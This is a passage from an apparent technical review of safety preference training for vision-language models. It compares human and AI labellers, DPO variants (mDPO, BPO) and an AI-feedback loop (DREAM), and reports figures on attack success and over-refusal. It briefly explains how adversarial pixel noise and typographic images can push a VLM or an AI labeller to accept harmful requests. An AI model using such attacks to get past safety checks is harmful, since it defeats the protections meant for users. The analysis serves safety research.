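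The safety scale Ji and colleagues describe for the data also matches the one in their GPT-4o prompt, so GPT-4o most likely ranked the answers. People did other parts of the work, such as the experts who graded how harmful the pictures were. Ji and colleagues report no agreement figure between people and GPT-4o on their own pairs. They say that annotators look at different parts of an image and interpret it differently, which is one reason the team added grades of severity, but they don't measure how often this happens.

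Humans ranked the answers in MMSafe-PO, but they did so without seeing any pictures. Li and colleagues had human evaluators check the entity recognition and picture matching, and used the results to improve both steps. They don't describe anyone ranking the answers again after Qwen-VL-Chat rewrote the requests.

Li and colleagues also list RLHF-V, an earlier multimodal data set, as human feedback. According to Ji and colleagues, people created this feedback by correcting segments of a model's answers. The corrections targeted hallucinations, meaning statements that don't match the image, so they provide no evidence about safety judgements.

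| Data set | Described as | Who ranked the answers | What they judged from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | AI feedback | GPT-4V, with Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision as fallback | Question, image and both answers |
| BeaverTails-V | Human feedback | Probably GPT-4o | Probably question, image and both answers |
| MMSafe-PO | Human feedback | People | Text conversation, before any image was added |
| SafeSora (video) | Human feedback | Crowdworkers | Prompt and both clips |

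In the three VLM data sets, only the people who checked a sample of SPA-VL are known to have had the picture when comparing answers to a harmful request. Comparing models trained on MMSafe-PO with models trained on SPA-VL would therefore not isolate the effect of human versus AI feedback, because the human labellers and GPT-4V judged different material.

### The agreement figures

Zhang and colleagues checked their AI labels by comparing GPT-4V's choices with human choices on 530 random pairs for each of SPA-VL's three question types. They also checked the AI judges they used to evaluate trained models.

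| What the judge decided | AI judge | Cases | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, easy questions | GPT-4V | 530 | 96.66 |
| Better answer, hard questions | GPT-4V | 530 | 97.74 |
| Better answer, hard statements | GPT-4V | 530 | 93.77 |
| Safer answer, HarmEval | GPT-4V | 265 | 98.11 |
| More helpful answer, HelpEval | GPT-4V | 265 | 100 |
| More helpful answer, Anthropic-Helpful (text only) | GPT-4 | 200 | 91.00 |
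| Whether an attack succeeded, AdvBench plain | GPT-4 | 520 | 99.80 |
| Whether an attack succeeded, AdvBench with suffix | GPT-4 | 520 | 99.40 |

Across the three question types, people and GPT-4V disagreed on about 63 of 1,590 pairs, or 4%. Their agreement is far above the 50% expected if both chose at random. But Zhang and colleagues don't say how many people checked the labels, or whether they had already seen GPT-4V's choices. People are more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose it independently.

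The perfect score on HelpEval is particularly suspect. The test has GPT-4V judge its own answers against a trained model's, and Zhang and colleagues found that it tends to pick its own answer as the winner when the two are equally helpful. People also agreed with it more often on wins than on ties and losses. The HelpEval score was based on wins alone, so the 100% probably leaves out the cases where agreement was worse. The AdvBench figures could also be easy to achieve if the answers checked came from a model that refuses nearly everything.

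Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label the material first and GPT-4o judge it afterwards. GPT-4o received the annotation guidelines and, because it could not take video, a few still frames from each clip, chosen where the picture changed most. Agreement was low on overall preferences and on the four separate aspects of helpfulness. As the researchers added frames, agreement moved towards 0.5, the level expected by chance. It was lower on informativeness, which depends on movement. But GPT-4o agreed closely with the crowdworkers on harm labels. The researchers concluded that such models could not yet replace people as preference labellers. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

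A judge can reach high agreement on harm labels without detecting any harm. The crowdworkers found no harm in 76.29% of the clips, so a judge that called every clip safe would agree with them about three-quarters of the time. Each of the 12 harm categories is rarer than harm overall, so always answering "no" for a category would give even higher agreement. Always giving the same answer would not produce such high agreement on preferences between two clips.

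### Why the two studies differ

The pairs are part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues drew the two answers in each SPA-VL pair from models with different safety records, which makes a clear difference more likely. The two clips in a SafeSora pair come from the same prompt. Most clips are harmless, so if each clip appears about equally often, more than half of the comparisons must be between two harmless clips. In one example, the prompt asks for an adorable creature among greenery. The worker marked both clips as safe but still had to name the safer one. A second person or a model could match that choice only by luck.

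Easy pairs can't account for all of SPA-VL's agreement, though. In at least 46% of its training pairs, MD-Judge rated both answers safe. Even if all 63 disagreements fell among such pairs, people would still have agreed with GPT-4V on about 91% of them.

The 91% agreement with a model on pairs of safe answers is much higher than people seem to reach with each other. Dai and colleagues trained one model to predict their crowdworkers' helpfulness preferences and another to predict their harmlessness preferences. The models matched the workers 65.29% and 72.41% of the time, which Dai and colleagues call consistent with the human agreement reported for text. If people agree with each other on only two-thirds to three-quarters of ordinary comparisons, the 91% figure needs explaining.

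The agreement might come from Zhang and colleagues' filter, which removes pairs where GPT-4V was undecided or inconsistent. But the training set keeps 93,258 samples from 31,894 images, or 97.5% of the total expected at three per image. Unless they drew new answers to replace the discarded pairs, the filter removed very few. The agreement might also be high because the answers differed plainly in quality, since they came from twelve models of uneven ability. The checkers may also have seen GPT-4V's choice before making their own. Having several people label the same 1,590 pairs blind would settle this and show how often the people agreed with each other.

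Agreement also depends on the task, because deciding whether something is harmful is easier than ranking two acceptable outputs. Results within each study support this. In Zhang and colleagues' checks, agreement was at least 99.4% on whether an attack had succeeded, but 91% on which text answer was more helpful. A classifier that Dai and colleagues trained on their harm labels matched human judgement 82.94% of the time, compared with 72.41% for their model of harmlessness preferences. Ji and colleagues' model, trained on 30,000 BeaverTails-V pairs, separated safe answers from unsafe ones 89.7% of the time and picked the safer of two answers 80.4% of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because agreement on a yes-or-no judgement can be high when one label is common.

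In SafeSora, GPT-4o saw only still frames from each video. Its agreement with people fell as the number of frames grew, which suggests that it struggled with handling many images at once as well as with predicting human preferences. SafeSora therefore probably understates how well a model would agree with people when comparing two written answers to a question about a single picture, while SPA-VL probably overstates it.

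### Errors in the AI labels

Agreement with people is only one way to check a label. MD-Judge rated 11.7% of SPA-VL's chosen answers unsafe, or nearly 11,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the rate varied by category, from 5.88% for false beliefs to 17.89% for persuasion and manipulation.

Not all of these are labelling errors, because when both answers are harmful, the less harmful one is the right choice. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs are errors, meaning that an unsafe answer beat a safe one. As a rough estimate, if the safety of the two answers in a pair were independent, both would be unsafe in about 7% of pairs, and an unsafe answer would have beaten a safe one in about 4%, or some 4,000 pairs. The true number is probably lower, because some questions draw harmful answers from many models. MD-Judge also makes mistakes, so some of the chosen answers it flagged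 may be safe.

Length is a subtler problem. The gap between chosen and rejected answers (626 against 519 on average, apparently in characters) isn't uniform across the 15 categories of harm:

| Categories | Unsafe rate of rejected answers (%) | Chosen answers compared with rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five, including unfairness, false beliefs and risky finance | 27 to 32 | 29% to 41% longer |
| The other ten, including security threats and fraud | 41 to 52 | From 1% shorter to 24% longer |

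Length made little difference in some categories where the rejected answers were more often harmful, but the longer answer tended to win where the rejected answers were more often safe. This pattern would be expected if GPT-4V chose on safety when it could and otherwise on something close to length. The longer answers may also have been better, since a useful reply to a question about finance needs some detail. People often prefer longer answers for the same reason, so the human check might not reveal a bias towards length.

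The written reasons that accompany AI verdicts can also be wrong, even when the verdict is sensible. Ji and colleagues print an example in which a user asks how to get past the security measures shown in a picture. Before safety training, the model's answer mentions phishing and malware, then warns that bypassing security is illegal and unethical. After training, it gives advice on strong passwords and software updates. The AI labeller judges the second answer safer, which seems right, but its stated reason criticises the first answer for not discouraging the behaviour, even though that answer ends with a warning against it.

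AI labellers also disagree with each other, and by a wider margin than the 4% gap between GPT-4V and people in SPA-VL. Ji and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision, Meta's safety classifier for text and images, against the labels in their BeaverTails-V evaluation set. It matched those labels 64% of the time and flagged 71% of the cases they marked as safe. The precision and recall they report imply that about 63% of the cases were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have done about as well. Their own classifier reached 85%, but they had trained it on BeaverTails-V labels, and so on the same definition of harm. Llama Guard may be a poor classifier, or it may apply a stricter definition. Either way, a developer who used it to label the same data would get a very different set of preferences.

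## Training on human labels compared with training on AI labels

GPT-4V and people disagreed on about 4% of the SPA-VL pairs that Zhang and colleagues checked. The harm to the trained model depends on the kind of disagreement as well as the amount. Random errors weaken the preference that DPO learns, while errors that consistently favour one kind of response teach a different preference.

### Random errors

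Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time, and a careless labelling process then flips 5% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

The first product covers the labels for A that stay the same, and the second covers the labels for B that flip to A. In the Bradley-Terry model behind DPO, the scaled margin that best fits a preference rate $p$ is its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The flips reduce this margin from 2.94 to 2.25. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model would shift the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by 22.5 nats relative to the reference model, instead of 29.4.

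The margin stops there because of how DPO weights each pair's gradient. When the model implies a probability of 0.905 for A, each pair that favours A has a weight of 0.095, and each pair that favours B has a weight of 0.905 in the opposite direction. Pairs favouring A are about 9.5 times as common, so the gradients cancel. Once the model has learned the preference, a single mislabelled pair therefore has far more influence than a single correct one.

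| Labels flipped at random | Log-odds if 95% of people prefer A | Log-odds if 70% of people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 27% | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The model still learns to rank responses correctly as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, but the flips weaken clear preferences proportionally more than slight ones. This is a drawback in safety training, where the preference for a refusal over working instructions for a crime should be among the clearest.

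The last row of the table may roughly correspond to human labels. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a text-only safety data set, crowdworkers agreed with one another on 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. If every pair had one right answer and the workers erred independently, each would have been wrong about 27% of the time. An AI labeller that differs from people on 4% of pairs looks much better, although Zhang and colleagues' figure may understate the disagreement.

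Some of the disagreement among people isn't error, though. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference judgements are inherently subjective, and that developers should choose annotators who reflect the population the model will serve instead of trying to remove the variation. If people are split 60 to 40 on a pair, DPO should learn a small margin. Most data sets carry one label per pair, so a developer can't tell whether a label reflects a split population or a careless annotator.

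Researchers can estimate how much label noise harms a model by correcting for the noise and measuring the improvement. *RE-PO* (2025) does this by estimating how reliable each annotator is and updating the estimates during training. It applies the correction to MultiPref, a set of text comparisons from 227 people, and tests the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general helpfulness. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. So unreliable labels probably lowered these models' win rates by at least three or four points. The test did not measure safety, and the correction may help for reasons other than noise.

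### Errors that lean one way

An average agreement rate can hide a serious problem if the errors cluster. If SPA-VL's 15 harm categories were equal in size and 4% of its labels were wrong, all in one category, about 60% of that category's labels would be wrong. DPO would then learn the reverse of the human preference in that category, even though overall agreement would still be 96%.

AI labels are more prone to this problem because one model usually labels nearly all the pairs, so its tendencies recur throughout the dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's preference mechanism and the human one. That definition helps find faults in an AI labeller, but it treats the human mechanism as correct.

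Human labellers can share a bias too. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes annotators who ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some of them favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A model trained on those rankings would learn to recommend that hotline, and measuring agreement between annotators who shared the habit would not reveal it.

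More data of the same kind doesn't fix a shared bias. Suppose labeller $k$ scores an answer as $r(y) + b_k f(y)$, where $r$ is real quality, $f$ is some feature such as length, and $b_k$ is that labeller's liking for it. For any number $c$,

$$r(y) + b_k f(y) = \big[r(y) + c f(y)\big] + (b_k - c) f(y)$$

Comparing labellers shows how much more one of them likes long answers than another does, but not whether all of them like long answers too much, because the labels would be the same either way. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for removing annotator bias from DPO, has the same limit, because preference data determine annotators' biases only up to a common offset. The developer must therefore declare which features count as bias. *BA-DPO* calls that choice normative and recommends involving the people it affects.

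For multimodal safety data, someone has to decide whether a longer refusal is better. SPA-VL's chosen answers are longer on average than its rejected ones, and the data can't be used to tell whether GPT-4V was right to prefer them.

### What text-only comparisons found

Researchers worked on replacing human labels for text models before most multimodal safety datasets existed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the comparisons that train the reward model, whereas in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) a model makes them. The best-known use of RLAIF for safety is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between answers by following written principles. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harmful means.

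Their alternative, rule-based rewards, breaks a safety policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement holds, and the total reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness. There are so few weights $w_i$ that fitting them takes minutes on a laptop, using synthetic answers that the policy ranks. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

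For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a second model on human safety labels. Annotators with months of practice on similar material rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, following detailed guidelines, and supplied an ideal answer. The researchers used PPO to train both safety models and a third model for helpfulness only. Members of the research team then rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

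| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 score of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.64 | 98.13 | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.00 | 84.70 | 91.7 |
| AI-graded rules | 97.27 | 97.01 | 97.1 |

Human labels produced the safest and most cautious model. The safety ordering was the same on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, where 99.8% of the human-labelled model's answers were free of disallowed content, against 96.0% for the model trained on rules and 69.3% for the one with no safety training. The F1 score, which rewards balance, puts the human-labelled model below the one with no safety training, but a developer who cared mainly about avoiding harmful answers would rank the three differently.

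The experiment changed the labelling task as well as the source of the labels. The annotators gave each answer one overall rating, while the AI grader answered many narrow questions, which Mu and colleagues say language models answer more accurately than broad ones. Both models also relied on human judgements of helpfulness. The result is good evidence that narrow rules with an AI grader can do better than broad human ratings at reducing over-refusal, but weaker evidence that an AI would do better than people at the same task.

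Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grader, whose accuracy on the statements rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. Safety stayed about constant across that range, but models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. They suggest that a weak grader mostly encourages refusal. If so, the grader's errors pushed the model towards caution rather than simply weakening training, as random label flips would.

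In the other test, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced over-refusals by 16% compared with that reward model alone. AI feedback can therefore correct a bias that came from people, at least where the developer has identified the bias and written a rule against it.

A more recent text-only study favours human labels on a different measure. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tests how closely a model's answers to questions about values match those of people in different countries. It compares models trained on a preference set labelled by people with models trained on one labelled by a GPT model, using both DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In most pairings, the model trained on human labels matched people's answers at least as well as the one trained on GPT labels. Neither kind of label made the models systematically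 fairer across countries. These results are weak evidence about refusals, because a model that reproduces human opinions accurately may still give harmful answers.

### One starting model, five preference sets

*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the closest multimodal comparison, which was meant to show that the paper's new safety data set of 53,101 requests was better than older ones. The researchers fine-tuned each of three VLMs on 20,000 examples from the new set. From that starting point, they then ran preference training on different data sets with the same optimisation settings. The table gives the average share of answers that a classifier, SingGuard-8B, judged harmless on eight safety benchmarks.

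| Preference set | Who ranked the answers | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 87.14 | 88.98 | 90.52 |
| RLHF-V | People | 87.18 | 89.36 | 90.23 |
| MM-RLHF | People | 95.46 | 93.94 | 93.03 |
| SPA-VL | GPT-4V, with Gemini as fallback | 93.77 | 94.58 | 95.27 |
| BeaverTails-V | Probably GPT-4o | 93.71 | 96.14 | 94.77 |

The ranking of the last three sets changes with the model. MM-RLHF, which has human labels, comes first on Qwen2-VL and last on the other two models. Averaged over the three models, MM-RLHF scores 94.1, SPA-VL 94.5 and BeaverTails-V 94.9, a spread of less than one point. The two sets that people labelled differ by more than five points. The choice of what to label matters more here than the source of the labels.

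RLHF-V's human corrections target hallucinations, and training on them left all three VLMs almost unchanged. According to Nguyen and colleagues, MM-RLHF covers a broader range of tasks, including conversation, mathematics and video understanding, and more than 50 annotators ranked its answers with support from eight research experts.

The datasets also differ in their requests, images, answers and sizes, and these differences could easily hide an effect of the labeller. Size matters a great deal. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on different amounts of their own data, the average score rose from 87.90 with 1,000 examples to 95.85 with 20,000. The datasets' ranking can also depend on a single benchmark. On Qwen3-VL, SPA-VL leads MM-RLHF by 2.2 points, but the two are practically tied when JailBreaKV is excluded.

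Some of the tests also come from the same source as the training data. Training on BeaverTails-V gave every model its highest score of the three datasets on BeaverTails-V's own test questions, by between 0.3 and 3.2 points. Training on SPA-VL gave no such advantage on SPA-VL's own test, where it ranked second with Qwen2-VL and last with the other two models. Wu and colleagues averaged each result over three runs but don't report error bars, so it is hard to know which of the smaller gaps would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

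AI feedback also affects the runs that use human labels. The starting model was trained on the answers that scored highest under two reward models, which Wu and colleagues had trained on the judgements of another AI model, Qwen3.5-397B. The MM-RLHF run therefore adds human feedback to a model already trained on AI feedback. SingGuard-8B, which judges the results, had also voted on which of Wu and colleagues' requests were safe. If the judge shares the AI labellers' preferences, it could understate the value of human labels.

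Sorting the datasets by label source takes care. *SGM* (2025), which presents a method for making multimodal models less toxic, describes BeaverTails-V as having human preference annotations. If GPT-4o did rank the answers in BeaverTails-V, relying on that description would put the dataset in the wrong row of the comparison.

### AI feedback as a training loop

SPA-VL's labels are fixed before training starts, and most of its answers come from models other than the one being trained. AI feedback is cheap enough that developers can instead score the model's own answers, train on them, and then score its new answers. *DREAM* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety method for VLMs around this idea.

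The method starts with a teacher model, InternVL2-26B, which examines a request one part at a time: the typed instruction, any other text, the content of the image and any text inside it. For each risk it finds, the teacher records the source, the category and the harmful content. The student model is first trained to imitate answers that the teacher wrote when given these records.

Preference training then repeats the following steps three times:

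1. The student writes several answers to each request, 20 in the main experiments.
2. The teacher gives each answer a score from 0 to 10 for how many of the listed risks it deals with.
3. The teacher gives a second score from 0 to 10 for whether the answer is safe and still does what the user asked.
4. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen one, the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the student on the pair.

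Because each round uses fresh answers, the pairs reflect the student's current mistakes. People could hardly label answers at the scale required. In a larger experiment, Liu, Guo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 30,000 requests from SPA-VL, or 300,000 answers in a single round.

The main test was SIUO, a set of 167 questions in which the text and the image are each harmless but the combination is risky. An answer passes only if it is both safe and useful. FigStep contains typographic attacks, and MOSSBench contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

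| Model | SIUO, safe and useful (%), before → after | FigStep ASR (%), before → after | MOSSBench refusals (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.78 → 28.74 | 62 → 8 | 2.00 → 16.33 |
| InternVL2-8B | 22.16 → 37.72 | 54 → 12 | 4.67 → 27.33 |
| InternVL2-26B | 17.96 → 39.52 | 50 → 8 | 8.33 → 21.00 |

InternVL2-26B, which labelled its own training data, improved the most on SIUO. Since it had no stronger labeller, its gain must have come from learning to make, without a prompt, judgements it could already make when prompted to look for risks step by step.

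Most of the gain for LLaVA-1.5 came before any preference training. In the ablation, imitating the teacher raised the number of SIUO questions it passed from 17 to 40 out of 167, and the DPO rounds raised it to 48. The last eight could be due to chance. Replacing the teacher with human scorers would change the DPO rounds, so the experiment is poorly suited to detecting a difference between human and AI labels.

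The larger experiment gives stronger support for the loop. LLaVA-1.5 passed 38.32% of SIUO after DREAM training on 30,000 SPA-VL requests, compared with 24.55% after ordinary DPO and 31.74% after PPO on the same amount of data. PPO produced safe answers more often than DREAM (51.50% against 47.31%) but useful answers less often. All three methods used AI feedback, and DREAM also differed in its training answers and its imitation stage, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

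SIUO also suits DREAM unusually well because the teacher's first score rewards much the same behaviour that SIUO tests. SIUO counts an answer as safe only if it points out the specific risk in the question, so a polite refusal that doesn't name the risk would fail.

The teacher misses some risks, and the loop passes these gaps on to the student. Liu, Guo and colleagues checked the teacher's risk lists on 100 requests, using GPT-4o to decide which risks were real. About 96% of the listed risks were real, but the lists included only 82% of all the real risks. The first score gives the student no credit for identifying a risk that the teacher missed, and repeating the loop doesn't help because the same teacher scores every round. Random errors by separate human labellers would be more likely to average out.

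### Relabelling the same pairs

A clean test would have people and a model label the same multimodal safety pairs, then train one copy of a VLM on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. No published study appears to have done this, with or without adversarial images.

Some studies come close to comparing human labels with AI labels. Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO on BeaverTails-V's safety labels and, separately, on its helpfulness labels. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change. On BeaverTails-V's own test, the safety win rate was 0.793 after training on the safety labels and 0.235 after training on the helpfulness labels. On MM-SafetyBench, the figures were 0.766 and 0.529. The same model probably produced both sets of labels, with only the question changed. Human and AI labels that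 answer the same question would have to disagree very often to cause a gap that large.

*Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) used the same procedure to train separate reward models on labels from GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA-1.6-34B. Each labeller judged about 1.2 million pairs of generated images. The reward model trained on GPT-4V's labels predicted preferences most accurately, followed by the one trained on Gemini's. GPT-4V had also matched people's choices best in a preliminary test, so a labeller that agrees more with people seems to produce a better reward model. However, the study did not concern safety, and it had no human labels of its own pairs to serve as an upper limit.

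The missing experiment is especially important for adversarial images because an AI labeller is usually a VLM itself. Pixel noise designed to make one VLM accept a harmful request might also affect the labeller's judgement, whereas a person would only see a strange picture. A developer can avoid this risk by showing the labeller the clean original, since the noise doesn't change what the user is asking. This doesn't work for typographic attacks, where the drawn text is the request and the labeller has to read it.

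## Changing the DPO loss so that the image counts

The DPO loss compares two answers to the same request, so a model can lower it by learning which answer sounds better without using the image. This can happen whether people or an AI supplied the labels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) called this the unconditional preference problem in *MDPO*. Several groups have since added a second comparison to the loss to make the model's preference depend on the image.

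### Training with the pictures removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a data set of answers from 12 VLMs. They then trained a second copy on the same pairs with every image removed. They tested both copies on MMHalBench, a set of questions about pictures, where GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 and checks it for hallucinations. The copy trained without images scored about the same or slightly better.

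The result is striking but less decisive than it looks, because two runs can easily match when neither has taught the model much. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28. The category scores are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests 96 questions in total, so the gain is about 16 points out of a possible 576.

Other results from the same experiments support the diagnosis. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues added more training pairs, Bunny's score rose steadily with a loss that includes the image but not with ordinary DPO. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO lowered the score slightly, from 2.19 to 2.14, and raised the share of answers with hallucinations from 57% to 65%. When a question contained a false statement about the picture, the DPO-trained Bunny often accepted it and answered accordingly.

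The problem persists in newer methods. Wu, Wang and He (2026) report in *PEA-DPO* that models trained with multimodal preference optimisation often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with the critical content removed.

### The three terms of mDPO

The loss that Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed, mDPO, adds two terms to the standard one. All three use the same quantity, the scaled change in an answer's log-probability since training began:

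$$s(y, I) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, I)}$$

The text $x$ is the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out. The first term is ordinary DPO, which compares the chosen and rejected answers under the same image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w, I) - s(y_l, I)\big)$$

The second term keeps the chosen answer and changes the image. $I$ is the original picture and $I'$ is a spoiled version:

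$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w, I) - s(y_w, I')\big)$$

Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats with the original picture. If the model ignored the picture, the log-probability would also rise by 2 nats with the spoiled one. The margin would then be zero and the loss would stay at 0.69, its value before training, so a preference based on wording alone does not reduce this term. If the log-probability instead fell by 1 nat with the spoiled picture, the scaled margin at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 0.3 and the loss would fall to 0.55.

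The third term, the anchor, deals with a weakness of DPO that has nothing to do with images: the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues observed this happening often in multimodal training. Their anchor rewards the chosen answer for gaining probability in absolute terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w, I) - \delta\big)$$

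They set $\delta$ to 0. If the chosen answer has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 3, the anchor loss is 0.60. If the chosen answer has lost 1 nat and the rejected one has lost 6, it is 0.74. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.47 in both cases. The anchor discourages the model from lowering the chosen answer's probability but doesn't prevent it, since the other two terms can outweigh the anchor.

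The full mDPO loss is the plain sum of the three terms. The ablations on Bunny show how the terms work together. Object HalBench, the second test in the table, measures how often an answer mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

| Training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Object HalBench, answers with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| Response term only (DPO) | 2.28 | 44.3 |
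| Response and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| Response and image | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| All three | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image term helps more than the anchor on both tests. On MMHalBench, the two together add 0.68 to DPO's score, more than twice the sum of what each adds alone. This may be because the image term, like the response term, depends only on a difference, so a model can satisfy it by making the answer less probable with the spoiled picture without making it more probable with the real one. The anchor discourages this.

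About half of the gain over DPO came from questions with a false premise, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17, probably across only 12 questions. The image term is meant to improve answers to such questions, but the overall gain therefore depends on a few answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B the overall improvement was smaller, from 2.14 to 2.39.

Hallucinations may have dropped partly because the models said less. On AMBER, a third benchmark, Bunny's answers mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the pictures after mDPO, compared with 74.1% after DPO. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call this loss minor. In a separate comparison on MMHalBench, experts preferred the DPO model's answer on 11% of the questions and judged the mDPO model's answer as good or better on the rest.

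### Choosing the spoiled picture

What the model learns from the image term depends on how the rejected image differs from the original. Wang, Zhou and colleagues got the best results when the rejected image was a random crop that kept less than a fifth of the original. The crop shares colours and textures with the original but usually lacks the information needed to answer. With an unrelated image as the rejected one, 40.7% of Bunny's Object HalBench answers mentioned an absent object, compared with 27.0% with the crop. An unrelated image is too easy to tell from the original, so the model can reject it with only a rough sense of the scene.

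Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, extend this criticism to pictures made by an image generator or found by search. Such pictures often differ from the original in style or background, and a model can learn to react to those differences instead of the detail that matters. Their method edits one detail, such as an object's colour or presence, and leaves the rest unchanged. They produced 19,453 pictures this way and found that the edits also improved several other preference methods.

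They also object to the mathematics. In ordinary DPO the factor $Z(x, I)$ cancels because both answers respond to the same text and image. In the image term the pictures differ, so there are two different factors, and a derivation from Bradley-Terry gives the margin

$$s(y_w, I) - s(y_w, I') + \beta \log \frac{Z(x, I)}{Z(x, I')}$$

The image loss drops the last part, which nobody can compute and which differs for each example. Deng and colleagues argue that dropping it makes the loss optimise a biased target.

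The objection is correct, though it may matter less in practice than in theory. If the missing part is a fixed number for each example, omitting it changes the size of that example's gradient but not its direction. The image loss would still push the answer's probability up with the right picture and down with the wrong one, but the push would weaken too early or too late.

Deng and colleagues put both pictures into one prompt and add an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The chosen and rejected answers then share the same input, so $Z$ cancels again. Because people normally send one picture, a further term transfers what the model learns from the two-picture prompts to ordinary ones. They report the best overall results on five benchmarks. Like mDPO, their method targets hallucination, so neither method's results show whether an image term improves refusals.

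### Blind Preference Optimisation

Li and colleagues applied the idea to safety with Blind Preference Optimisation (BPO), which is based on two observations about LLaVA. They call the first modality co-defence. LLaVA had no safety training with images, yet it still handled some harmful requests safely after the dangerous part was moved from the text into a picture. Human evaluators compared its answers to each request in both forms. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the training that links words with pictures, which lets the language model's safe behaviour carry over to images, though they acknowledge that it does so only partly.

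The second observation, called modality cheating in the paper, is that the model relied too much on wording in the ten-case test with the drugs and the suitcase. If the wording caused those refusals, the model's safe answers to the original pictures didn't show much understanding of the pictures either.

BPO adds a second rejected answer to each pair. Li and colleagues remove the picture from the request, give the text alone to the reference model, and record its answer, $y_b$. They assume that this "blind" answer is worse than the chosen one because the model wrote it without the visual information. The loss is

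$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w, I) - s(y_l, I)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s(y_w, I) - s(y_b, I)\big)$$

Both comparisons use the full request, including the picture. The picture is left out only when the model writes $y_b$. BPO therefore varies the answer while mDPO varies the image, so the objection about $Z$ does not apply to BPO.

The assumption about the blind answer is weaker. VLMs are often safest on text-only requests, so some of the blind answers must be good refusals. The second term then trains the model to prefer the human-chosen answer to another safe one, which teaches it little about the image.

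Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO and with BPO on MMSafe-PO, their converted set of human rankings. The figures below are percentages of unsafe answers or successful attacks, so lower is better.

| Test | Before training | DPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSafe-PO | 38.55 | 17.82 | 10.91 |
| MM-SafetyBench, text only | 77.08 | 75.60 | 58.04 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 45.37 | 45.18 | 42.50 |
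| MM-SafetyBench, drawn text | 71.52 | 60.71 | 63.87 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and drawn text | 72.14 | 61.96 | 62.98 |
| MM-SafetyBench, average | 66.52 | 60.86 | 56.85 |
| HarmEval | 44.15 | 28.30 | 7.55 |

BPO beats DPO on all three benchmarks, by 19 answers out of 275 on MMSafe-PO and by 55 out of 265 on HarmEval. On MM-SafetyBench, however, its lead in the average comes entirely from the text-only questions, which is awkward for a method meant to make the model attend to images. On the versions with drawn text, BPO did slightly worse than DPO. The contrast is sharpest on the fraud questions, where the attack success rate without a picture was 74.03% under DPO and 8.44% under BPO, but with drawn text it was 48.05% under DPO and 55.19% under BPO.

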